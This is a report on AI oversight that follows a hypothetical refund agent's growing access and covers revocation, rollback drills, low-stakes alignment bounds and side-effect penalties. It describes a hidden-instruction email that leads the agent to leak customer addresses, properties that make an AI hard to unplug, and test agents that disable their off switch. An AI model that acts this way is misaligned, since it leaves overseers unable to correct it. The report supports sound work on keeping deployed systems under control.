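# Tracking the accumulated access of AI systems and rehearsing their withdrawal

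## What accumulates in an AI deployment, and what reversing it means

An AI agent is a system that acts through tools over many steps, for instance by running code, sending messages or moving money. An agent in regular use tends to gain more tools, wider permissions, money it may spend, stored data, and people who rely on it. Most of these additions have a good reason, and most look harmless on their own. Researchers in AI safety, computer security and industrial safety have proposed that operators keep a running record of everything an agent has accumulated and practise taking it away. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how much damage a system could do before anyone corrects it and how long the correction takes. *Low stakes alignment*, an essay in alignment theory, calls a situation low-stakes when any small number of an AI's decisions matters little.

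An imaginary retailer sells household goods online and receives about 400 refund requests a day, which six clerks handle. It brings in an AI agent to help, and over a year the agent's role grows.

| Month | What changes | Reason at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent gets read-only access to orders. It drafts a decision, and a clerk issues the refund. | Clerks spend too long looking up orders. |
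| 3 | It may issue refunds itself, up to $100 each. | Clerks were approving nearly every draft. |
| 5 | It gets an email account in the retailer's name. | Customers want an answer the same day. |
| 7 | It gets a login to a supplier portal, where it claims credit for faulty goods and orders replacements. | Claims were expiring before anyone filed them. |
| 9 | It gets stored memory, with notes on customers, suppliers and past exceptions. | It kept asking staff the same questions. |
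| 12 | Five of the six clerks have moved to other jobs. The sixth handles the cases that the agent passes on. | There was little left for them to do. |

The retailer's managers made several small decisions, each defensible, that together put one AI system in charge of payments, correspondence, purchasing and a department's working memory. Nobody ever decided to give it all of these roles. The agent can refund up to $100 at a time, with no limit on the number of refunds.

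### Why capability does not settle what a system can do

The refund agent's surroundings have changed between month 0 and month 12, though the model inside it could be the same. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, describe these surroundings with three terms. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity in the environment through which an AI system can affect the world, such as the retailer's payment system or mail server. A *permission* is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. The *deployment context* is the intended use and the environment the system runs in. An AI that transliterates archive documents for an army and an AI inside that army's targeting system share an environment but differ in intended use, and a malfunction in the targeting system would do far more harm.

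A system's affordances can differ from its permissions. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a system may be able to reach a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish. Another may have permission to publish but no connection to the site, so the permission has no effect until somebody connects it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI systems that companies run internally, divides permissions into read, write and execute. The refund agent went from reading to executing in month 3, a step that may well have looked smaller in the list of connected systems than the new email account did.

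The definition of affordance comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, which uses it to distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it can obtain from its current situation. For example, a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find a calculator, so adding them is a reachable capability. A test of the model alone measures none of this well. The refund agent's contextual capabilities grew with every row of the table. Its reachable capabilities probably grew faster, since an agent with an email account can ask a supplier's help desk for a higher ordering limit, which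 no one at the retailer would have to approve.

Reviewing each permission separately also misses the risks that permissions create in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) makes this central to its case, arguing that every permission in a chain may look innocuous while the combination creates a risk. A well-known example among security researchers is the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, stress that this danger comes from what an agent holds together rather than from any single call. The refund agent could already read customers' orders. In month 5 it completed the set when it gained an email account, which a manager had approved with response times in mind. It now receives mail from strangers and can send mail to anyone, so a customer's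 message containing hidden instructions might be enough to make it send out other people's addresses.

### Access, resources, lasting effects and dependencies

What a deployment gathers falls into four kinds, and they differ in how easily an operator can see them.

Access comprises the affordances and permissions, and is wider than what the retailer formally granted. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as every operation on every resource that it can cause the deployment to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. The agent may no longer need some of this authority. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege creep as a capability staying reachable after the last step of work that justified it. The paper's smallest example is a three-step task in which an agent reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message,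 and each step needs one permission.

- If the operator grants all three permissions at the start, the agent holds two it does not need at every step, a surplus of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.
- If the operator grants each permission when the work first calls for it and never takes it back, the surplus is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.
- If each permission expires with its step, the surplus is zero.

Every call in all three cases is properly authorised, so checking the calls can't distinguish the cases. Creep is the part of the total that an operator could remove without harming the work. A total can grow without creep, as the refund agent's did. That agent still uses everything it holds, so removing any of it would harm the work.

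Resources are the money, data, computing power and stored memory a system can use. Memory deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on state kept from earlier sessions, and describes how stored records come to act like authorisations. A saved preference silently fills in the arguments of a tool call. A cached credential keeps working long after the user meant it to lapse. A summary written months ago outweighs fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily. If the refund agent has noted that a certain supplier never asks for photographs, that note now shapes every claim it files, even though no manager approved it. The survey also found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving such state than on governing, recovering or relinquishing it.

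Lasting effects are changes the system has made in the world that remain after it is gone, such as refunds paid, promises sent by email and stock ordered. *AI Debris* (2026) extends the idea beyond single transactions. It argues that retired AI systems continue to influence behaviour, decisions and trust, so switching a model off does not remove the risks it brought.

A dependency is a person, process or other system that would fail or suffer without the AI system. Nobody grants a dependency, so no access log records it. The last row of the table adds nothing to what the refund agent can do, but it may be the hardest row to reverse. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about chemical plants and hospitals, describes how organisations usually come to depend on AI: they rewrite procedures around AI dashboards, hire staff into workflows that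 assume the AI, and practise manual operation less often.

*Accumulated access* means all the affordances, permissions, resources and dependencies that a deployment holds at a given time. It excludes lasting effects, because the deployment no longer holds them. Those effects become relevant when an operator asks how much a correction can still repair.

### Four meanings of reversal

Suppose the retailer discovers in month 13 that the agent has been refunding goods that customers never sent back, because a note in its memory misstates the returns policy. The managers agree that they must "reverse" the deployment, but that word covers four different jobs.

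**Stopping the system.** An engineer ends the agent's process within a minute, but work the agent has already started may continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a detailed example in which an agent has placed a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with an outside provider before the shutdown. The controller is then told that the cancellation succeeded, revokes the original token and sees the local process exit. A remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real effect. At the retailer, the agent had submitted forty replacement orders on Friday morning, and the supplier ships them on Monday.

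**Revoking access** means the retailer withdraws the agent's credentials. This can work even when stopping the agent has failed, because a process that is still running can do little harm if it has no access to anything. It can also fall short, because a token may already have been used to create another token or to authorise a job that no longer checks it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an active session, from de-provisioning, which removes the agent's identity and all its entitlements. An agent that has undergone only revocation may keep its registration and trust relationships, leaving a dormant threat. It is also an error to revoke too much, such as a supplier login that the warehouse software shares and needs for legitimate deliveries. Users can't always revoke access themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers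 and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke a permission after giving it, although most of the five commercial agents it examined do.

**Undoing its effects.** *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the change must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A corrected entry in the retailer's own order database can meet all three, though restoring an old copy of a file may wipe out what a colleague has added since. The refunds fail because the money is in customers' accounts, and the emails fail because customers have read them. *CoAgent* (2026), which builds an undo script into each tool an agent uses, lists external mail and payments as operations that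 cannot be reversed. The retailer can ask for the money back, but that compensates for the refund rather than undoing it, and some customers will refuse. Physical harm done through a robot cannot be undone, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out in its discussion of rollback services.

**Doing without the agent.** On Monday 400 new requests arrive. When six clerks shared the work, each handled about 67 a day, so the one who remains is more than 300 behind by evening. The other five could come back from their new jobs if their new managers agree, but they left without learning how the agent now files supplier claims. Even after stopping its agent, revoking every credential and correcting its database, the retailer may be under pressure to switch the agent back on by Wednesday. Conversely, a firm with a well-practised manual team can work without its agent for weeks and still never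 recover the money.

The four jobs interfere with one another. If the engineer wipes the agent's memory to remove the bad note, that may also delete the only explanation of why each refund went out, making it much slower to identify the wrongful ones. If the retailer revokes the portal login first, nobody can use it to cancel the forty orders. The jobs also take different amounts of time. Stopping the agent took a minute, but revoking its access might take an afternoon, recovering the money some weeks, and rebuilding a refund team longer than that.

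### Budgets, re-baselining, tripwires and drills

Four proposals address this situation. Budgets, re-baselining and tripwires track the total, and drills test whether correction still works. The proposals come from different sources, including research on access control, a design for agent operating systems and a forum post on industrial safety. They do not form a single established method, and none of these sources sets out all four. Parkinson and colleagues say it is an open question how well their own scheme works in practice.

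A *budget* caps a running total. One kind, an affordance budget, limits the access or effect that a system may build up before somebody must approve more. For example, the scheme of Parkinson and colleagues charges an agent for extra authority for as long as the agent holds it. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) tracks actions instead. It adds the loss expected to remain after all recovery from each action to a total, and the runtime refuses or escalates the next action once the total reaches the cap. Such a budget would limit the sum, which the $100 limit does not.

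*Re-baselining* is a periodic review that requires fresh justification for all current access and sets a new baseline, the reference state for measuring later change. The retailer's mistake was to compare the agent at every review with its state a few months earlier, so each review found only one reasonable addition. Re-baselining would have required the retailer to justify all of the agent's access at once. Several sources propose similar measures, though not re-baselining itself. Under Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, extra authority expires, leaving a small baseline that only the owner can change. Stix and colleagues advise reassessment at set intervals and whenever the risk profile changes, and Sharkey and colleagues want an audit of any decision that expands a system's affordances. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent approved to read a calendar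 that later gains email, files or payments with no change in its code, and would require fresh approval for such additions. However, approving each addition separately can repeat the retailer's mistake if the approver looks only at what is new.

A *tripwire* is a threshold on a measured total that the operator sets in advance, along with a specific response. Unlike a budget, which blocks any action that would cross the threshold, a tripwire triggers its response after the threshold is crossed. Mohammadi tests one tripwire, a circuit breaker that halts a whole fleet of agents when observed losses reach a limit, as an alternative to the budget. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* uses a different kind of trigger. Corrupted inputs, a plant nearing its safety limits, or an operator's sense that something is off would each move the AI to an advisory role or switch it off. These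 triggers track the system's health and provide little information about how much it has accumulated. The retailer could set a tripwire on dependence that freezes all new grants when fewer than three employees have processed a refund by hand in the past quarter.

A *reversibility drill* is a planned exercise in which the operator actually stops, restricts or rolls back a system to learn whether this can be done and how fast. The test proposed in the forum post is whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for rollback to be a tested procedure rather than an informal instruction to restore an old prompt. Practice may lag behind these proposals. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts on AI agents, including research papers, and found recovery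 or rollback clearly present in 2 and partly present in 38. The documents seldom specified which effects anyone could undo, though the systems behind them may have controls that their makers never described.

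## The theoretical case for watching the total

Keeping a running record of an agent's access and practising the removal of that access both take staff time. The case for doing them starts from an assumption that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made precise in 2021. He wanted to study how to give an AI system a good objective without solving every other safety problem at once. He therefore assumed that any small number of decisions matters little, which rules out sudden disasters and leaves only average behaviour over long periods to worry about. Under this assumption, if a system behaves badly for a while, its developers collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. Whether this low-stakes condition holds depends on the system's surroundings, so an operator who keeps granting access can make it false without changing the model.

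### Christiano's definition

An AI system makes T decisions, responding to inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] with outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T].

- U[t](y) is the value people can expect if the system gives output y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step.
- ρ, the damage bound, is the largest possible difference between U[t](y) and U[t](y′) for any two outputs at any step.
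- k, the correction delay, is the number of decisions before learning takes effect. Developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it has to make decision t + k.

The goal is a total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve, meaning that the shortfall is at most a fixed multiple of ρk√T once T is large.

If the refund agent's worst decision in month 3 loses $100, and it makes 400 decisions a day that staff correct overnight, then ρ is $100 and k is 400. The agent could lose ρk, or $40,000, before anyone changed it. Christiano notes that the bound is only meaningful when this product is small compared with the total value at stake. As corrections repeat, the bound grows with √T, so it allows only ten times the shortfall for a hundred times as many decisions, and the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth.

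A long delay also means the bound takes longer to become informative. With a multiple of one, ρk√T exceeds the worst possible loss, ρT, until T passes k², which takes 400 days for the refund agent. Developers could shorten this wait a great deal by running k copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy has its feedback before its next turn, which replaces k with √k in the formula.

Christiano argues for the bound in two steps, for the case k = 1. First, because U[t] assumes aligned behaviour after step t, the value still attainable at step t + 1 equals the value left after the output at step t. The gap between a perfect run and the actual run is therefore exactly the sum of the shortfalls from each decision. Second, results from online learning, the theory of systems that learn while they act, limit this sum if the training loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys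 where training could get stuck. Neural network losses are not convex, but Christiano argues informally that a similar limit should still hold, partly because weak training would hold back an aligned model just as much. He also accepts that nobody can compute U exactly, since it can take years to find out whether some decisions were right.

### Why gaining access scores as harmless

Suppose the refund agent asks a supplier's help desk for a higher ordering limit and gets it. U for that request is calculated as if the agent will behave perfectly from then on, and an aligned agent would never abuse the limit, so the request scores almost the same as not asking. But with the higher limit, a single bad order can lose the retailer $5,000, whereas a bad refund could lose $100.

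Christiano's accounting is still correct once every step is counted. If the agent later places a ruinous order, the loss is counted at that step, and since ρ is the maximum over all steps, it was at least $5,000 from the start. In practice, though, an operator who estimates ρ in month 3 from the decisions the agent can make then gets $100.

*low vs high stakes alignment*, an undated personal note on Christiano's work, describes a sharper version of the problem, in which a catastrophe requires 100 preconditions, none harmful in itself. The note leaves open whether meeting a precondition should already count as harm, or whether this is a high-stakes failure or something else. Under Christiano's definition it seems to be high-stakes. An aligned successor would leave the last precondition unmet, so the first 99 steps score near zero and the hundredth carries the whole loss, which makes ρ catastrophic.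 But an operator judging steps one at a time would learn this only at the hundredth. The note describes work on high-stakes alignment as preventing any particular action from causing something really bad, and puts harm from many small steps outside its scope.

Christiano himself warned that a situation can be dangerous even when each decision has low stakes. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still gradually do enormous harm there if people could not understand what it was doing. His concern was comprehension rather than access, but a manager who understands each grant of access can still fail to add them up, as the retailer's managers did.

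### Letting the stakes and the delay grow

Christiano treats ρ and k as constants. This report extends his treatment by letting both change over time, so ρₜ is the most that decision t can change and kₜ is the delay at that point. For the refund agent, ρₜ jumps when it gets a login to the supplier portal, and kₜ rises when the clerks who would have noticed its errors move to other jobs. Because k counts decisions, the delay can also grow without anyone becoming slower. One day covers 400 decisions at the original workload and 4,000 at ten times that workload.

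If each quantity rises by 20% a month, each is about 8.9 times as large after a year (1.2¹²), and their product is about 80 times as large (1.44¹²). The cost of the refund agent's worst decision would rise from $100 to about $890, and its delay from one day to nearly nine, so the amount it could lose before correction would rise from $40,000 to about $3.2 million. A reviewer who looked at either quantity alone would find only a ninefold increase. The 20% growth rate is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. At 10% a month the product rises about tenfold in a year, and at 5% it roughly triples.

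For convex losses, theory gives a fairly exact answer to whether learning from mistakes keeps up with growing stakes. *A regret minimization approach to fixed-point iterations* (2025) proves a bound for AdaGrad-Norm, a training method that sets the size of each step using the gradients so far. A gradient measures how steeply the loss changes with the system's choice. The shortfall against any fixed choice is at most D√(2 Σ‖uₜ‖²), where D is the width of the set of allowed choices and ‖uₜ‖ is the size of the gradient at step t. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, treats the closely related AdaGrad method by splitting the learning problem into a smaller one for each coordinate.

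If each gradient is no larger than a fixed multiple of ρₜ, the bound becomes a constant times √(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_T²). This condition is needed because a convex loss can vary little overall and still be very steep near the edge of its domain. When every ρₜ equals the same ρ, the sum is Tρ² and its square root is ρ√T, which agrees with Christiano's bound for k = 1.

Now suppose ρₜ grows in proportion to time, so that ρₜ = ct for some constant c. The sum of squares is then about c²T³/3, and its square root is about 0.58cT^1.5. This grows faster than T, so the guarantee no longer implies that the average shortfall per decision shrinks. The guarantee stops implying this once ρₜ grows as fast as the square root of time, because the bound then grows in proportion to T.

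The argument is weaker if the value at stake also grows. With ρₜ = ct, the worst possible total loss is about cT²/2, and the bound is a shrinking share of it. A retailer whose sales grew as fast as its agent's powers might reasonably accept larger losses, though customers whose addresses leaked would benefit little from the extra sales. If the stakes grow by a fixed percentage, recent decisions dominate both sums and the share stops shrinking. At 20% a month, it levels off at about what constant stakes would have reached after eleven months. If the delay keeps growing as well, the share rises again.

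*Scale-Free Online Learning* (2016) shows the risk of fixing the scale of losses in advance. Most existing algorithms of this kind took an upper bound on future losses as an input or assumed one. Once losses exceed that bound, an adversary can make the shortfall arbitrarily large. Scale-free algorithms need no such bound, and their shortfall grows in proportion to the largest loss. By analogy, a retailer that sets its review schedule for $100 mistakes cannot rely on that schedule for $5,000 ones, and will find out that the scale has changed only if somebody measures it.

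### What makes a system hard to unplug

None of this explains why ρ or k would rise. The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut addressed that after officials at the British Foreign Office asked him whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He listed six properties that make unplugging an AI harder. They concern the mechanics of stopping a system, and most apply whether or not the system has any motive to resist. The last column of the table is this report's interpretation.

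| Property | What it involves | Raises |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react. | ρ |
| Imperceptibility | People fail to notice its growing power or its harmful ends in time. | k |
| Robustness | Backups and redundancy leave no single part whose removal would stop it. | k |
| Dependence | Removing it would harm people and systems that rely on it. | k, and some ρ |
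| Defence | It can resist or deter attempts to disable it. | both |
| Expansionism | It copies itself, spreads or grows. | both |

Rapidity does not change the delay but makes the decisions within it more dangerous. Defence affects both quantities because weapons or hacking skills that protect a system can also do harm. Dependence mainly lengthens the delay, since everyone who would lose their livelihood or comfort has some reason to oppose the shutdown. It can also raise ρ, because one bad decision affects everyone who relies on the system. Expansionism often produces the other properties, and exponential growth tends to go unnoticed until it is suddenly fast.

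Several of these come from good engineering. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious flaw and design it out, which makes a payment system more reliable but also harder to stop later. Sourbut thought developers had clear incentives to build in robustness, and roughly similar incentives for rapidity and dependence. He expected imperceptibility, defence and expansionism to arrive later. He thought dependence would cause trouble first, perhaps as much through emotional attachment as through economic need, and real withdrawals of AI systems offer some evidence on this. A retailer that tracked only permissions would miss redundancy and dependence, which account for much of what lengthens k.

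### Reach through other agents

A permission list is incomplete in another way once a company runs several agents, because one agent can act through others. Christophe Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* extends the old security principle of least privilege, under which every user holds only the permissions a task requires. The paper counts the actions of every agent that a given agent can influence as part of what that agent can do. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The set of all actions an agent can reach this way is its *effective autonomy*.

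Suppose the retailer adds two agents. The refund agent writes to a returns log. A stock agent reads that log and writes purchase orders, and a payment agent reads the orders and pays suppliers. If the refund agent wrongly logs eighty kettles as faulty, the stock agent may order eighty more and the payment agent may pay for them. The refund agent's effective autonomy therefore covers everything the three agents can do. The stock agent's covers its own actions and the payment agent's. The payment agent's covers only its own actions, because neither of the other agents reads anything it writes.

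If the retailer gives the stock agent access to the returns log last, the change appears in the record as one read-only permission for the stock agent. But it also extends the refund agent's reach to supplier payments, even though nothing on the refund agent's own list has changed.

Parisel measures reach by distance in the company's structure. Two resources whose branches meet only at the top are 1/2 apart, and the distance is divided by four for each level further down that they meet. Parisel then multiplies the distance by a factor between 1 and 2 to account for the resources' sensitivity. The operator sets two thresholds: θ is how serious a link between agents must be to count, and τ is the maximum distance between any two actions within one agent's effective autonomy. Every link that counts also needs explicit approval.

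In the paper's worked example, a finance agent's own actions are at most 0.055 apart. The maximum rises to 0.219 when the measure includes an engineering agent that reads the same queue and can also read a signing key. In another case, one agent requests a release and writes the evidence that a second agent uses to approve it. Both agents stay under the threshold τ, but the theory flags them because the requester can influence the decision.

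This lets an operator compute something close to a total. However, the model is a snapshot that leaves out time and revocation delays, so it provides no information about k. It records potential influence, which may never occur. It also sets the distance between reading a file and deleting it at zero, because both actions concern the same resource. Parisel's procedure does require a new calculation whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change, so an operator could compare successive snapshots.

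More abstract results also suggest that reviewing agents one by one is not enough. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that the safety of a system cannot be inferred from the safety of its individual agents. In its example, α₁ matches β₁ and α₂ matches β₂, and only a matching pair is dangerous. Since α₁ works safely with β₂, and α₂ with β₁, any approved list that permits those safe pairs must include all four agents, so it also permits the dangerous pair α₁ and β₁. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for capabilities that require two others at once, and shows that three capabilities are enough to produce the problem. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, analyse a small model by hand and find that when agents only add to shared state, whatever persists can only reduce the further authority that a violation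 needs. These proofs establish that harmful combinations can exist, but not how common they are in the agents companies run.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues apply this reasoning to society as a whole. They sort scenarios in which people lose control of AI by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Severity corresponds loosely to ρ and persistence to k. Society enters a *state of vulnerability* once a sufficiently capable future system has, or could get by itself, enough resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Society can be in this state before anything has gone wrong, which they compare to sitting on a powder keg.

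People could create a state of vulnerability by granting AI systems broad access under competitive pressure, or an AI system could create one by getting around its limits. The trigger for a loss of control would then be either misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, a failure unrelated to the system's goals. Their example is a fault in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which responded to a question about one rare string of text by explaining the word "distribute". Solving alignment would not remove such faults. They conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control, and that each change in a system's capabilities or access renews the risk. They recommend avoiding that state if possible, and otherwise using testing, monitoring and emergency plans to keep preventing a loss of control.

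The claim that disaster will eventually happen depends on how the yearly chance changes over time. A 1% chance every year adds up to 63% over a century, but if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never passes 2%. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, and their reasons for thinking the chance will stay above zero are better than their reasons for thinking it won't fall. The argument still supports watching access, since access is one of the few factors that operators control directly. It also applies to gradual build-up, because one of their cases of suspended danger is a system that is accumulating resources while nothing bad has happened.

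Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, try to guard against a system expanding its own access. They keep irreversible decisions and critical resources out of its control, and they limit how fast its authority to expand its own permissions and capacity may grow without outside approval. They claim that these three conditions together keep an AI system's control below that of the institutions governing it. The proof does not establish this ceiling, because a cap on the rate of growth still permits an unlimited total over unlimited time. The third condition would need to limit total growth.

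### Could checks on each action make tracking redundant?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still see no need for a running total. If a reliable checker examined every action before it took effect and blocked the harmful ones, an agent's total access would not matter. The retailer could give the refund agent its bank password and rely on the checker to refuse any bad transfer.

For some harms, it is right to judge each action only by its own effect. *MobileGrail* (2026), a checker for agents that operate phone apps, does this. In its example, an agent picks the wrong recipient for a payment, enters an amount and taps "Send", which opens a confirmation screen. *MobileGrail* counts these steps as safe and only tapping "Confirm" as unsafe, because that moves the money. A checker that always caught that last step could safely allow the earlier ones. However, it must predict each action's effect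 in advance, and the screen may not show whether "Send" will open a dialog or complete the transfer.

Other harms have no such step. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, calls action-by-action authorisation "structurally insufficient" for harms that come from combining permitted actions. The refund agent's combination of customer data and outgoing email is an example. *ToolGuardian* (2026) found that single tool calls were easier to check than combinations. Without the rules linking data sources to destinations, its checker still handled single calls correctly but failed on harmful combinations. Simulations of cumulative budgets quantify a similar failure of per-action limits.

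Muruaga also proves that checks can block every forbidden combination if the checker keeps the session's history, compares each request with a complete list of forbidden combinations, and admits requests one at a time. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, data leaks fell from between 75% and 100% to zero, while the agents' useful work fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points depending on the setting. Attacks that manipulated data were harder to stop and fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. So the sceptic has a point, but a checker that consults everything an agent has done so far is already keeping a kind of running total. Muruaga's checker covers a single session and assumes that attackers cannot operate across sessions, whereas the refund agent's access built up over a year and its memory carries notes between sessions.

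The harm from a bad action that a checker misses depends on what the agent could reach, so a checker that was good enough for $100 refunds may not be good enough for $5,000 orders, even if its accuracy stays the same. Risk also grows with the number of actions. Shu and Wei use the standard formula 1 − (1 − p)^N for the chance of at least one irreversible loss in N independent actions, each with probability p. If p is one in 100,000 and the agent takes 400 actions a day, the chance is 0.4% on the first day and 77% over a year. Real failures often share a cause and arrive in clusters, which makes a loss-free year more likely and a bad year worse.

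Tracking probably adds little for an agent that gets fresh credentials for each task, keeps no memory, shares no files with other agents and does work that someone else could take over the next day. The refund agent nearly fit this description in month 0. By month 12, managers had moved five of the six clerks to other jobs, and no check on the agent's actions could have detected that, because the agent hadn't done it.

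## Formal results on baselines and on resetting them

An operator who tracks an agent's total access must choose a baseline to compare it with. Suppose the refund agent can pay out $40,000 a day when it first issues refunds, and this amount grows by 8% a month. The retailer sets an alarm for growth above 10% and resets the baseline to the current amount every month. The alarm never sounds, yet after a year the agent can pay out about $100,700 a day, 2.5 times the starting amount (1.08¹²). If the retailer had kept the first amount as the baseline, the alarm would have sounded in month two, when total growth reached 16.6%.

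Any alarm that restarts like this permits growth just below its threshold in every period, and a budget that refills each period has a similar weakness. Restarting less often helps only partly. With a quarterly restart, growth of 8% a month would set off the alarm, but growth of 3% a month would not, though it adds up to 43% a year. The drawback of a fixed baseline is that once the alarm has sounded in month two, it stays on for good, even if every later addition is justified.

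### Two ways to measure side effects

AI safety researchers studied the choice of baseline while working on a different problem. A robot told to carry a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, even if nobody mentioned the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward for changing its surroundings:

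reward − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The designer chooses the baseline and the measure separately.

Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already at x and shrinks with the number of steps it needs to get there. In the undiscounted version, it is the probability of ever getting there. For example, a world with two rooms and one vase has four states, because the agent can be in either room and the vase can be intact or broken. The agent can reach all four states while the vase is intact but only two after it breaks, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. A simpler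 measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, gives its maximum value for any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any change in how well it could achieve them:

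Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and ∅ means doing nothing. The method divides the penalty by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and subtracts λ times the result from the reward. The auxiliary goals can be random, and in one test world five of these were enough to prevent the side effect, probably because an action that blocks one goal tends to block many others.

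Relative reachability counts only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation also counts gains, which makes the second method more relevant to accumulated access. A supplier login lets the refund agent achieve more without taking any option away, so a measure that counts only losses would score it at zero. Turner and colleagues counted gains with correction in mind, because an agent that avoids being shut down keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. In their tests, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder changes that people want.

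### Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

Both papers compare three baselines. The third column below gives a rough counterpart for each in a record of the refund agent's access.

| Baseline | Reference state | Counterpart for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The access it held in month 0 |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | The retailer today, had it never brought in an agent |
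| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Last month's access, with no new grants |

A starting-state baseline penalises an agent even for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps with or without touching the sushi. Under both relative reachability and attainable utility, agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. With the same baseline, a rise in orders would count as the refund agent's doing even if an advertising campaign had caused it.

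An inaction baseline removes this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can penalise the agent for preserving a good result. In another test, a vase was about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earned a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. With most of the measures tested, agents rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

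The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent has no later penalty to avoid by offsetting the action's effects. However, simply comparing the state after the action with the state after inaction misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at that step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage.

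Turner and colleagues calculate how much this can matter in an example where an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and a discount factor γ makes each later step worth slightly less. Disabling the switch at step 1 is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing at step 1 is worth γ/(1 − γ), because they assume that the agent will pursue the goal from step 2, when it can still disable the switch. The penalty is the difference, exactly 1. With γ = 0.996, the value in their experiments, comparing disabling the switch with actual shutdown would have given a penalty of 250.

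The remedy is to simulate both branches forward, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and compare the results. Turner and colleagues simulated up to nine steps. Their full method, which combines stepwise inaction, these simulations and a penalty for gains as well as losses, got the best outcome in all five of their test worlds, while every variant they tried failed at least one. Agents with a starting-state baseline disabled the off switch in Turner's tests but not in Krakovna's. The penalty's weight may explain this difference, since Krakovna and colleagues chose the best weight for each test world, and Turner's agents also left the switch alone once the weight λ exceeded 1.

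Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it would be harmful. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving a car on a winding road and will crash if it does nothing, so it is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, by month 12 nobody but the refund agent can handle 400 requests a day, so a customer whose valid claim it rejects is no worse off than if the agent had done nothing. With an inaction baseline, more of the agent's harm goes unpenalized as the retailer comes to rely on it more.

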